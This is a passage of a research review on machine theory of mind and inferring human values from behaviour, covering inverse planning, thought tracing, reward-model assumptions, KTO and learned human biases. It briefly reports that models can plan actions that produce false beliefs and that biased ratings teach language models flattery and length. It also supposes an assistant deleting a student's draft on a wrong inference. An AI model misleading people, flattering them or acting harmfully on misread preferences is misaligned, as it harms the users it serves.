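*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model to propose hypotheses about what a person wants and to estimate how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule. In the paper's main example, a person can at first see only that a Chinese restaurant is open. They walk on until they can see that a Japanese restaurant is closed, then turn back and eat Chinese food. A sensible observer would conclude that they like Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican, which was also available. Given 20 candidate hypotheses, GPT-4o assigned this one a probability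 of 1.2% when asked directly. The method, using the same model, assigned it 48.4%.

The method also helps when some of the evidence is uninformative. In another test, an office worker called Alice eats plain food three times because she is ill or has little choice, and Thai food once. Her true tastes include Thai and Indian food. GPT-4o alone assigned 62% probability to her liking plain or comforting food and 5% to the two correct hypotheses, while the method assigned 37% to the correct ones. The method estimates how likely each choice would be for someone with each set of tastes, and a sick person who loves Thai food may well order something plain.

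*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) introduced thought tracing, which infers a character's thoughts without a formal model of how people choose. A language model reads a story one step at a time and infers what the character could perceive. It keeps four hypotheses about the character's thoughts, written in ordinary sentences. After each action, it rates how likely that action was under each hypothesis on a six-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The method then replaces hypotheses that did badly with copies of better ones. The researchers designed this procedure, but the language model makes all the psychological judgments in it.

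*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) goes further and has the language model choose the structure of the cognitive model. In one example, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey nibbles them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging the bouquet. AutoToM must infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model contains only the state of the world, what Kavya observed and what she believes, and it gives each answer a probability of 0.50. AutoToM scores a model by how certain its answer is, minus a small penalty for each mental variable. This model scores below the threshold, so AutoToM adds Kavya's goal and her action, since a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to arrange roses she knows are damaged. If adding variables doesn't help enough, AutoToM includes earlier events in the story.

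This scoring rule rewards certainty, so it can favor a model that gives confident but wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes fails to identify a relevant mental variable and ends up with an inadequate model.

| Method | What the researchers still write | Test | Language model alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model-augmented inverse planning | The steps from preferences to actions, and Bayes' rule | Questions about the goals of somebody searching a flat | GPT-4: 34.0% | 67.5% |
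| Thought tracing | The cycle of guessing, weighting and replacing | Reworded stories about moved objects | GPT-4o: 59.5% | 76.0% |
| AutoToM | A menu of mental variables, how they may connect, and Bayes' rule | Five benchmarks combined | GPT-4o: 63.4% | 80.9% |

AutoToM did almost as well when it chose its own models as when people specified them for each benchmark. It scored 82.7% with the human-specified models, less than two points higher than with its own. The options it chooses from still come from decades of psychology.

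The gains in the table were uneven. On the questions about goals in the flat, the method of Gelpí and colleagues scored 67.5% overall, compared with 74.0% for people, but it did much worse when the person being watched held a false belief. On those questions it scored 46.6%, compared with 42.7% for GPT-4 alone and 76.7% for people. Most of its improvement came from questions where the person had just learned something new. The method got 80.4% of those right and GPT-4 got 2.7%, a score so low that GPT-4 must have been making a systematic mistake.

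Thought tracing worked less well for goals. Kim and colleagues report that it improved every model on every benchmark, but in their own results Llama 3.3 70B fell from 47.0% to 44.0% on their version of the flat-searching test. On the questions about goals alone, scores fell for all four language models, and Llama's fell from 42.9% to 27.6%. Asking the models to reason step by step after the tracing raised three of the four above their original scores.

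Kim and colleagues read through the errors and found a likely reason. When a person kept coming across the same object while searching, the language models tended to infer that the person was looking for it. An inverse planner would infer the opposite, since someone who wanted the object would have picked it up the first time. Thought tracing lacks the assumption that people take what they want when they find it, and the language models did not reliably supply it. An assistant with this bias would keep offering people things they had already decided not to take.

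### Reasoning models on their own

Kim and colleagues also tested early reasoning models, with mixed results. On the flat-searching test, OpenAI's o1 scored up to 76.5% without any help, compared with 69.0% for GPT-4o with thought tracing and step-by-step reasoning. Its lead was larger on the questions about goals, where it scored up to 60.2% compared with 42.9%. This favours scaled learning, because o1 had no theory of mind written into it and still did better on the goal questions, which matter most for an assistant.

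On the stories about moved objects, o1 did worse than GPT-4o with thought tracing. In these stories, someone moves an object and the model has to say where another character thinks it is. o1 was almost always right when the character had missed the move, but less than half the time when the character had seen it, which ought to be easier. The reasoning models seem to have learned to attribute a false belief to the character whenever an object moves.

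Later models show traces of the same pattern. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave classic psychological tests to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, which scored close to 100%. They then wrote new stories with small alterations like those that had caused GPT-3 to fail, such as a box whose misleading label the character wrote himself. There were 14 altered questions of seven kinds. On five of those kinds, Claude scored 100% when it reasoned first and 70% when it did not.

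GPT-5 earned half marks on one of the other two kinds, and every other score on them was zero. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it to a suitcase, and Adu comes back. The flower is not shut inside anything, so Adu would presumably see it as soon as he came in. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the alterations are obvious only to somebody who pictures the scene. They conclude that reasoning makes models better at finding the right answer but does not give them a new way of thinking about minds. With so few questions, the study can show that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

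Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models, most of them small and none a frontier model. Only 14 responded reliably to whether a character had seen an object move. The best model was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about eight percentage points in accuracy, as proponents of scaling would expect.

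Larger models can also act on what they infer. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to plan actions that lead others to hold particular beliefs, without persuading them in conversation. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants, though changes of context affected it more. Some of the tasks required producing false beliefs, so an assistant could use this skill to mislead people as well as to keep them informed.

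### A 2026 comparison, but not the one that matters most

No published study appears to have tested a full inverse planner against a 2026 frontier model on the same problems. The closest is *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4 on questions such as where Elizabeth thinks Isabella thinks Jacob thinks an object is. Its method, RecToM, starts with everything that happened and removes what Elizabeth could not observe, then what Isabella could not observe, then what Jacob could not observe. RecToM assumes that characters keep believing the last thing they knew until they see or hear otherwise. The language model interprets the story, and hand-written rules organise its work.

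GPT-5.4 answered 77.8% of 400 such questions correctly with step-by-step reasoning alone, and all of them with RecToM. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 92.3% to 98.5%. On Big-ToM, a set of more natural stories with questions only about what one character believes, GPT-5.4 already scored 99.0%, and RecToM added half a point.

RecToM's perfect score is less impressive because its rules for what counts as observable match the test stories. For example, they assume that everyone notices when anyone enters or leaves a room. Lei and colleagues say that defining what is observable in open-ended settings would need further work. The method also tracks only beliefs and does not infer goals from actions, so its score is not evidence for inverse planning.

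In a further experiment, Lei and colleagues replaced the code that updates each character's beliefs with instructions telling the language model to apply the same rules. GPT-5.4 still answered everything correctly. A year earlier, Gelpí and colleagues had similarly found that small models did much better when ordinary code applied Bayes' rule, but GPT-4o did just as well when it applied the rule itself. Strong models can apparently carry out the inference when given the steps, but they do not always choose those steps unprompted. If so, the hand-built part could shrink to a page of instructions, and further training might make even that unnecessary.

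CLIPS combines a person's movements with their ambiguous words in order to help them, but it has not yet been compared with a current model on this task. Running its 55 problems on one would take little effort. Until someone does, claims that inverse planning is still ahead here rely on a comparison with a model from the time of GPT-4V, while the evidence that it has fallen behind comes from different tests.

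### What the inference costs

An inverse planner has to consider every combination of goal and belief that could explain what a person is doing. Suppose a household assistant allows for 10 goals and 3 objects, and the person might believe each object is in any of 4 places. The assistant then has to consider 640 combinations (10 × 4³).

10 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 640 combinations

Each combination of goal and beliefs needs its own plan, because a person who thinks the scissors are in the kitchen will take a different route from one who thinks they are upstairs. The assistant therefore has to solve 640 planning problems before it can interpret a single step. A fourth object raises the number to 2,560, and ten objects raise it to more than 10 million. If the assistant also has to track what the person thinks somebody else believes about the original three objects, the number rises from 640 to 40,960.

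CLIPS could check every possibility because its puzzle has four goals and its model doesn't include mistaken beliefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say checking them all becomes infeasible with enough goals, plans and commands. CLIPS already saves some computation by planning only around the person's current position and reusing earlier results.

Sampling saves much more computation, because the work depends on how many hypotheses the assistant keeps rather than how many are possible. The assistant might keep 50 of the 640 combinations, each with a weight. Whenever the person acts, it raises the weights of the combinations that made the action likely, drops the very unlikely ones and makes varied copies of the best. This method is called sequential Monte Carlo, and thought tracing is a loose version of it that keeps four hypotheses.

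A small sample is useful only if it contains good guesses, which a language model can help supply. Told that somebody is opening kitchen cupboards at noon, it will suggest that they want lunch before it suggests less likely goals. AutoToM gets its hypotheses this way and discards unlikely ones before doing the full calculation. Without that pruning, it used 53% more tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) for about the same accuracy. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot helper that does not have to calculate the best plan for every goal. A language model predicts what a person would do for each goal, and the robot compares these predictions with what the person did.

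The computation then shifts from planning to language-model calls. With 20 hypotheses and one call for each at every step, following somebody for five steps takes 100 calls. RecToM used about 6,600 tokens per question on the nested-belief stories, while GPT-5.4 reasoning on its own used about 600. Using eleven times as many tokens on every request is a heavy alignment tax, though a developer could reserve the method for requests that are ambiguous or where a mistake would be serious. A structured method can also use fewer tokens than a model that reasons at length. On the flat-searching test, GPT-4o with thought tracing and step-by-step reasoning matched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at 69.0% with less than half the tokens.

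An assistant that relies on a language model's suggestions may never consider an unusual goal, and Bayes' rule cannot assign any probability to a goal that is not on the list. An assistant that checks all 640 combinations avoids this problem, as long as its designers included the goal. Gelpí and colleagues warn that the model's suggestions may also be stereotyped. The missing goals would then tend to belong to people unlike those in the training data, and the assistant could be confidently wrong about these people however clearly they acted.

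## Why human values cannot be inferred without assumptions about human error

Even with a complete list of possible goals, an assistant could not infer a person's goals from behaviour alone, because people make mistakes in pursuing them. Someone who seems to act against their own interests may want something unusual or may be making a mistake, and their behaviour fits both explanations. A network trained on behaviour therefore needs some assumption about human error, and the assumptions that cognitive scientists write into their models may be wrong.

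### A £2 ticket worth £1

A woman buys a £2 lottery ticket every week. Each ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of paying £100, so it is worth £1 on average.

She may know the odds and enjoy the draw. If the excitement is worth £1 to her, then with £1 of expected winnings the ticket is worth £2, and a good assistant would leave her alone or offer to buy the ticket for her. Or she may take no pleasure in it but believe that the chance of winning is 1 in 50, which would make the ticket worth £100/50 = £2. She would then want somebody to tell her the odds. Or she may buy it out of habit, with no preference either way. An assistant could then drop it from her shopping list and save her £2 a week.

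Watching her for longer can rule out some explanations of why she buys the ticket, but not all of them. Suppose the prize rises to £300 and the price to £5, and she still buys. If the excitement were worth a fixed £1, the ticket would be worth only £3 + £1 = £4 to her, and she would not pay £5 for it. If she believes the odds are 1 in 50, the ticket is worth £6 to her, which fits. But her excitement might instead grow with the prize, so that it is always worth as much to her as the average winnings. The ticket is then worth £3 + £3 = £6, and this explanation matches the mistaken-odds explanation at every prize and every price.

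An assistant could try telling a woman who buys lottery tickets the odds of winning. If she stopped buying them, most people would conclude that she had been mistaken. That conclusion assumes she acts sensibly on new information, but hearing the odds may instead have spoiled the fun.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function says how much the person wants each outcome. The planner is everything that turns those wants into actions, including all the person's biases and slips. Together they produce the person's policy, which is what the person does in each situation:

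planner(reward function) = policy

An observer sees only a person's policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner that turns it into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann assume, in the observer's favor, that it already knows the whole policy, so no further data could help. A network like Centaur, trained on millions of human choices, would at best come close to that knowledge.

The first result has a one-line proof. For any reward function, some planner will combine with it to produce the observed policy, because a planner could ignore the reward function and output that policy. The woman's behavior is therefore compatible with her wanting anything. An assistant acting on this evidence also can't limit the harm it might do her, because whatever it does, there is a reward function under which its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst it could have done.

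When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they show that some absurd theories of a person are about as simple as any theory of that person can be.

| What the person wants | How the person pursues it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of actions |
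| To do exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what they do | Always picks the worst option |

Any complete theory of the person must contain enough information to work out the policy. A program that contains the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any row of the table. A sensible theory also has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make, which probably takes much more information.

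A sensible theory of a person's values and planning can also be reversed without changing the behaviour it predicts. If every want becomes an aversion and the planner seeks out what the person dislikes, the two changes cancel. The reversed theory needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

The proof holds only for a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the true theory is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann give examples, but no proof, for their conjecture that the true theory is more complex than the absurd ones. One example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full theory would have to include such details. Even if the conjecture is false, the true theory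 would only be about as simple as the absurd ones.

People often agree about what somebody else wants and where that person went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share further "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Their result rules out learning values from data alone, but they think a few of these assumptions might be enough for a system to learn the rest.

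### The psychology inside a reward model

Reward models already contain such an assumption: the softmax choice rule, in its two-option Bradley-Terry form.

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time. The odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of that is about 1. Under the rule, this equals the consistency parameter β multiplied by the difference in reward:

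β × (reward of A − reward of B) = log(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

If raters choose A 73% of the time, how much better A is depends on β, which measures how consistent the raters are. A is better by 1 if β is 1, but by only 0.5 if β is 2, because more consistent raters need a smaller difference to choose A 73% of the time. We cannot tell from the ratings alone which value of β is right.

If β is wrong by the same factor everywhere, it does little harm, because all scores are scaled by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The error matters more when raters are more consistent on some topics than others. Suppose they judge recipes carefully, with a β of 2, but mostly guess about tax law, with a β of 0.5. If they prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, the difference in value is 0.5 for recipes and 2 for tax advice. A reward model that fixes β at 1 assigns both a difference of 1, so training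 puts too much weight on better recipes and too little on better tax advice.

Systematic errors are worse than random ones. Suppose that raters lean towards longer answers, and that this adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the longer answer, whatever the content. When two answers are equally useful, 73% of raters choose the longer one. If the shorter answer is better by 0.5, the log-odds of choosing the longer one are still 0.5, and 62% choose it. The rule allows only for random mistakes, so the reward model treats length as something people value, and the language model learns to write longer answers. Collecting more ratings would make the estimate of 62% more precise but would not correct the bias.

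The same arithmetic applies to flattery, and so does the ambiguity of the lottery ticket. Some raters may enjoy agreement. Others may take it as a sign that the answer is correct, and would be annoyed to learn that it wasn't. A developer who subtracts the bonus raters give for length or flattery has decided that the bonus was a mistake, and the ratings alone can't confirm that. Voudouris and colleagues point out that as AI systems overtake people in more fields, raters will no longer be able to tell whether the answers are correct. They would then probably rely even more on length and tone.

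### Replacing the rule with prospect theory

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, instead models raters using prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and care less about each further step away from it.

KTO uses answers that someone has marked individually as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need comparisons. During training, the method calculates how much more likely the model has become to give each answer than it was at the start. It subtracts a reference point, an estimate of how far the model has moved in general, and passes the result through an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Training then favours changes that increase the value of the model's answers on this curve.

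Rating answers individually can record how good they are overall, which comparing them in pairs can miss. Raters may prefer one excellent answer to another 73% of the time, and one terrible answer to another 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same amount to both scores in a pair leaves the preference unchanged, so these comparisons can't show which pair was terrible.

The main rival was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry rule. In the 2024 tests, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On one set of school mathematics problems, KTO scored 53.5% and DPO 40.0%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples. These models are small and old by 2026 standards,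 but researchers have since built on KTO, as in *MR-Align* (2025), which aims to make reasoning models more factual.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses less of prospect theory than its name suggests. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the median person gave losses 2.25 times the weight of equal gains, but KTO gives desirable and undesirable answers equal weight by default. When Ethayarajh and colleagues made undesirable answers count twice as much, which is closer to the human figure, the model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. They also left out the theory's account of how people misjudge probabilities, because raters never see the probabilities of a language model's possible answers.

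The assumption about raters affects how well a large model performs, but a better score in mathematics is poor evidence that a method has correctly inferred what raters want. The version of KTO that trained the best models need not be the one that describes people most accurately. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no single rule is best everywhere and that developers should choose one deliberately.

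### Learning the errors instead of assuming them

Decades of cognitive science research on human error could provide better assumptions, which would help if researchers knew which error a person was making. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student has underestimated the work, as people often do. A system that instead assumes people overvalue short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

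Shah and colleagues tested whether a network could learn a person's errors from data. They simulated 12 kinds of walker in small mazes with rewards and penalties. Some walkers planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or were too confident or too cautious about slipping. Half of the 12 also acted with some randomness. The network had to learn how a walker planned and infer the rewards the walker sought. The researchers then calculated the best route for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward that route collected.

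When the researchers included the walkers' rewards in the training data for 7,000 mazes, the network learned the walkers' habits and recovered 89.5% of the reward in new mazes, averaged over all the walkers. When they left out the rewards but started the network as a near-perfect planner, it recovered 86.4%. The same kind of network recovered less when they trained it on the assumption that every walker followed the softmax rule (79.7%) or planned perfectly (67.0%).

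They also tried starting the network without any assumption that walkers are roughly rational. The results for a walker that plans perfectly are remarkable:

| How the system models the walker | Reward recovered | Actions predicted correctly in altered mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network that starts as a near-perfect planner | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network with no such starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

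The hand-written planner recovered nearly all the reward despite predicting the walker's actions worst, while the network that predicted them best had learned almost nothing about what the walker wanted. High prediction scores are difficult in these mazes because several moves are often equally good. We would expect this pattern from Armstrong and Mindermann's result, and it is a reason not to choose between cognitive models and networks on prediction scores alone.

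The hand-written planner was also fragile. It recovered more than 87% of the reward from every walker without randomness, even the biased ones, but only 8.7% when an otherwise perfect walker acted somewhat randomly. Shah and colleagues stress that learning a planner loses more accuracy than it gains, because the network only approximates a planner. Their averages are more favorable to learning, since the hand-written planner recovered 71.9% over all 12 walkers. They recommend a middle ground between flexible learning and known facts about human bias. All the walkers were simulated, and the networks were tiny compared with today's, so the exact percentages matter much less than the failure of the network that had no starting assumption.

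### How wrong a model of people can be

No model of human error will ever be perfect, so hand-built models are useful only if small mistakes in them lead to only small errors in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that whether this holds depends on the kind of mistake.

One proof gives a discouraging result for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. No matter how closely the assumed model matches a person's behavior, the inferred reward can be wrong by more than half the largest possible error. But the proof relies on a peculiar person, who behaves as the model predicts except at exactly the actions the observer recorded.

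For more ordinary people, Hong and colleagues prove a reassuring limit:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

The model's error is a standard measure of the distance between predicted and actual behaviour, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The number c is larger when the evidence points more sharply to one reward. Halving the model's error halves the limit, so a more accurate psychological model reliably helps.

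The limit holds only if choices respond to rewards in a regular way. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can break this condition. They warn that anyone who relies on the limit where it doesn't apply could get a catastrophically wrong answer without knowing it.

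The researchers also tested the idea on 10 people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed they played almost perfectly would infer the wrong position for the pad. The researchers then trained a network to imitate the players. As they mixed more of its behaviour into the assumed model of the players, the inferred position became steadily more accurate. The better model of human error came from imitation, which favours the scaling side, though the researchers could check the result only because they knew where the pad was.

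The proofs by Hong and colleagues assume that enough data would single out one true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would not if the observer knows nothing about the planner. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues start with a nearly correct model of the person and ask how much the remaining error matters.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors in a model of human behavior are harmless, even with unlimited data. By one of their standards, an error is harmless if the inferred reward ranks every possible course of action in the same order as the true reward. They prove that a mistaken model meets this standard only if the person behaves exactly as the model would predict for someone whose reward function differs from the true one but gives the same ranking.

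By this test, assuming a β of 2 for people whose β is 1 is harmless, since it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. Ignoring raters' bias towards long answers fails the test. The biased raters behave like unbiased raters who value length, and those values rank the answers differently from the raters' real values. The observer will therefore infer the wrong values, however many ratings it has.

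A person's bias can even make their preferences easier to infer, if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a walker near a dangerous hole who could reach a reward in either of two directions. A rational walker backs away from the hole wherever the larger reward is, so the observer learns nothing about which reward the walker prefers. An over-optimistic walker heads for the larger reward despite the hole. An observer who knows about the optimism can infer the walker's preference from that one step.

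### What people say about their mistakes

A proponent of scaling can object that language models learn from much more than people's choices. Their training text is full of remarks about what people wanted and where they went wrong. The woman with the lottery tickets, for example, might write to a friend that she loves the weekly draw, or that she wishes she could stop.

Strictly speaking, the theorem still applies to the woman's letters, because writing is also behaviour. A planner that ignores her wishes could produce her letters as easily as her purchases. She may have written "I wish I could stop" only because her friend disapproves of gambling. To treat the remark as evidence of what she wants, a system has to assume that people usually mean such remarks and usually know what they want.

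The objection is strong in practice. Assuming that people are mostly sincere is far safer than assuming that they follow the softmax rule, and no researcher has to write the assumption as an equation. A language model can learn it from how people in its training text respond to one another. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, starting from a near-perfect planner supplied the missing assumption. Training on human writing, including letters, may well do the same for a language model, which would then be unlikely to conclude that the woman hates money.

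An assistant trained on human writing may have to choose between conflicting but sensible accounts of human error. Armstrong and Mindermann explain why it can't simply defer to people's own judgement of their errors. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagree about which answer to a classic puzzle about gambles is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions in a survey can change what people say they value. The written record contains all these opinions, and somebody has to decide which of them an assistant should act on. Developers make such decisions whenever they write instructions for raters, whether or not they regard the decisions as psychology.

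The written record also reflects a shared mistaken belief that people choose more rationally than they do. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models from 2024 to predict people's choices in the 9,831 gambles that Peterson and colleagues had studied. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to people's real choices when the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices.

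The models did much better at interpreting choices the way people do. Liu and colleagues described 47 choices between groups of sweets, such as someone taking one sweet over two others, and asked how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Psychologists had already found that people interpret each other's choices as if they were almost perfectly rational. GPT-4o had apparently learned people's explanations of each other's behavior, which are less accurate than a theory of how people actually behave. Liu and colleagues suspect this is partly because editing removes mistakes from text before it is published.

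Newer models may be better at this, and fine-tuning on real choices can correct the predictions, as it did for GPT-4o with gambles described in words. But the 2026 finding that post-training makes language models less human-like is some reason to doubt that the problem has gone away by itself. An assistant that overestimates people's rationality would see a woman pay £2 for a £1 ticket, conclude that she enjoys the draw, and not mention the odds.

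## Using a cognitive model to constrain a large learned system

A developer who wants that assistant to mention the odds can keep the language model for the conversation and use an explicit model of how people misjudge chances to limit what the assistant concludes about the woman. In some designs, the explicit model computes the answer while the assistant is in use. In others, it only supplies training examples, and the finished assistant runs without it.

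Supporters of such hybrids argue that Bayesian models and neural networks help answer different questions. The neuroscientist David Marr compared studying perception to studying bird flight. Nobody can explain flight from feathers alone, because understanding the shape of a wing requires aerodynamics. A Bayesian model corresponds to the aerodynamics because it defines the problem, such as inferring a goal from a few steps, and the ideal answer given what the observer knew beforehand. A neural network corresponds to the wing, and it can come close to that answer without Bayes' rule built in, as the number-game network did.

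Unlike the cognitive model, a trained network accepts any sentence and avoids exact Bayesian calculation, but it lacks the cognitive model's standard for how confident its answers should be.

This argument shows that the two are compatible, but not that a developer should pay for both. If enough data would bring a network close to the ideal answer anyway, the Bayesian model would be useful for evaluating the network but not for building it. Bayes' rule also gives the ideal answer only to the problem as stated, so a wrong assumption about human error would produce the ideal answer to the wrong problem.

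### A new model for every canoe race

In its work on stacks of blocks, Tenenbaum's group used a design he calls "rational meaning construction", in which a language model only translates sentences into code and a probabilistic program does the reasoning. In the "model synthesis architecture", the language model also writes the program that describes the world. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents a version built around Llama-3.1-70B, the same open model that underlies Centaur.

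Suppose the system reads that Val and Gale lost the first canoe race to Sam and Kay, and has to say how hard Sam tried. It works in four steps:

1. The language model translates the result into a condition that the program must satisfy, and the question into a request for Sam's effort in race 1. The code uses names such as "lost" and "effort level" that have no definitions yet.
2. It then writes down, in English, what might matter and what depends on what. For example, strength varies widely between athletes, effort changes from race to race, and stronger athletes probably try harder. It produces eight drafts, scores them and keeps the best.
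3. It turns that draft into a probabilistic program that defines every name, including a rule for which team wins.
4. The computer runs the program many times with random strengths and efforts, and throws away every run in which Val and Gale did not lose. Sam's effort in the remaining runs is the answer.

A smaller race illustrates the last step. Suppose Sam races only Kay and wins. Each is equally likely to be weak, average or strong, with a speed of 1, 2 or 3 respectively, and effort doesn't matter. Sam wins in three of the nine possible pairings and is strong in two of those three.

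P(Sam is strong | Sam won) = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

Now someone mentions that Kay hardly slept and can barely stay awake. A fixed program about strength and speed has no variable for sleep, but the language model can add one, perhaps with a rule that exhaustion halves a rower's speed. Kay's possible speeds become 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Sam then wins in seven of the nine pairings and is strong in three of those seven.

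P(Sam is strong | Sam won and Kay was exhausted) = 3/7 ≈ 0.43

The victory is now weaker evidence about Sam because Kay's poor sleep partly explains it. The language model supplied the idea that sleep matters, and the program computed what that implies about Sam.

### Comparing the programs with people

Wong and colleagues compared the system's judgements with people's in three experiments on tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the first, 78 people read a detailed account of how strength and effort (or shooting accuracy) decide a contest. In the second, 80 people read a vaguer account and had to fill in the missing details. For the third, one group of volunteers wrote remarks that introduced new factors that would change a prediction, such as lack of sleep or an energy drink. Another 20 people then judged nine scenarios that each included one of these remarks. Participants answered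 each question by clicking five times on a scale, which let them show how unsure they were.

The system's average judgements generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. Llama on its own matched people's judgements less well overall, whether it answered directly or reasoned step by step. The gap was largest in the scenarios with new factors. In the biathlon, Llama alone did about as well as the full system.

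Llama on its own tended to give too much weight to surprising results. If a team lost once after usually winning, Llama sometimes rated it as the weaker side. A program that represents strength and effort separately can instead explain the loss as good athletes having an off day.

The third experiment is the smallest, but it is the most relevant to an assistant, whose users constantly mention things that no designer planned for. Wong and colleagues chose its nine remarks from 81, partly because each concerned a single athlete and a single new fact. People's judgements were also noisy, which makes it easier for a system to agree with people as closely as they agree with each other. Wong and colleagues expect leading reasoning models to do better than Llama on these tasks and also to write better programs, but their experiments do not show which improvement would be larger.

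### Learning to guess from a Bayesian

Writing and running a new program for every question takes a lot of work and computation. A developer can avoid most of this by using the explicit model as a teacher. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried this with a simulated flight-booking service in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, length, number of stops and price. For each feature, a user may strongly or weakly prefer high or low values, or not care. That makes 5⁴, or 625, combinations, and the researchers used 624, presumably leaving out the user who doesn't care about any feature.

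One choice can have several explanations. Suppose the options are a ten-hour trip with two stops for $100, a seven-hour trip with one stop for $370, and a nonstop four-hour flight for $750. Someone who takes the first probably wants to save money, but the choice fits equally well with a love of long journeys. The Bayesian Assistant starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely and updates their probabilities after every choice. By the fifth round, it picked the right flight 81% of the time.

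Most language models hardly improved between the first round and the fifth. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and people who played the assistant went from 39% to 47%. Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of each of three smaller models, one on the choices of an assistant that always knew the right flight and the other on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its wrong ones.

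| Correct recommendations, first round → fifth round | Before fine-tuning | Taught with right answers | Taught with Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Guessing at random would score 33%. Training on the Bayesian guesses worked better than training on the right answers, even though many of the Bayesian guesses were wrong. This is probably because the right answer in an early round depends on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed. A model that copies it learns to sound certain without evidence, while the Bayesian Assistant's guess is based on the evidence available so far.

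Qiu and colleagues report that the skill carried over to recommending hotels and to a web-shopping task with real products. The shopping result matters most for competitiveness because nobody can easily write an exact Bayesian model of people shopping for real products. A developer might only have to write one for a small, artificial task and let the language model generalise from it, which would greatly reduce the domain-specific engineering that Christiano worries about. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, two of the researchers, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), give personalised recommendations as an example of where the skill is needed.

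The new tasks still resemble the old one, since all of them involve learning what a customer likes from a few choices. The simulated users always choose the flight they value most, so the models had no human errors to learn from. The untrained models in the comparison are old by 2026 standards. Asking them to reason step by step did not help much, but a current reasoning model might need less teaching.

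### What the lessons leave in the network

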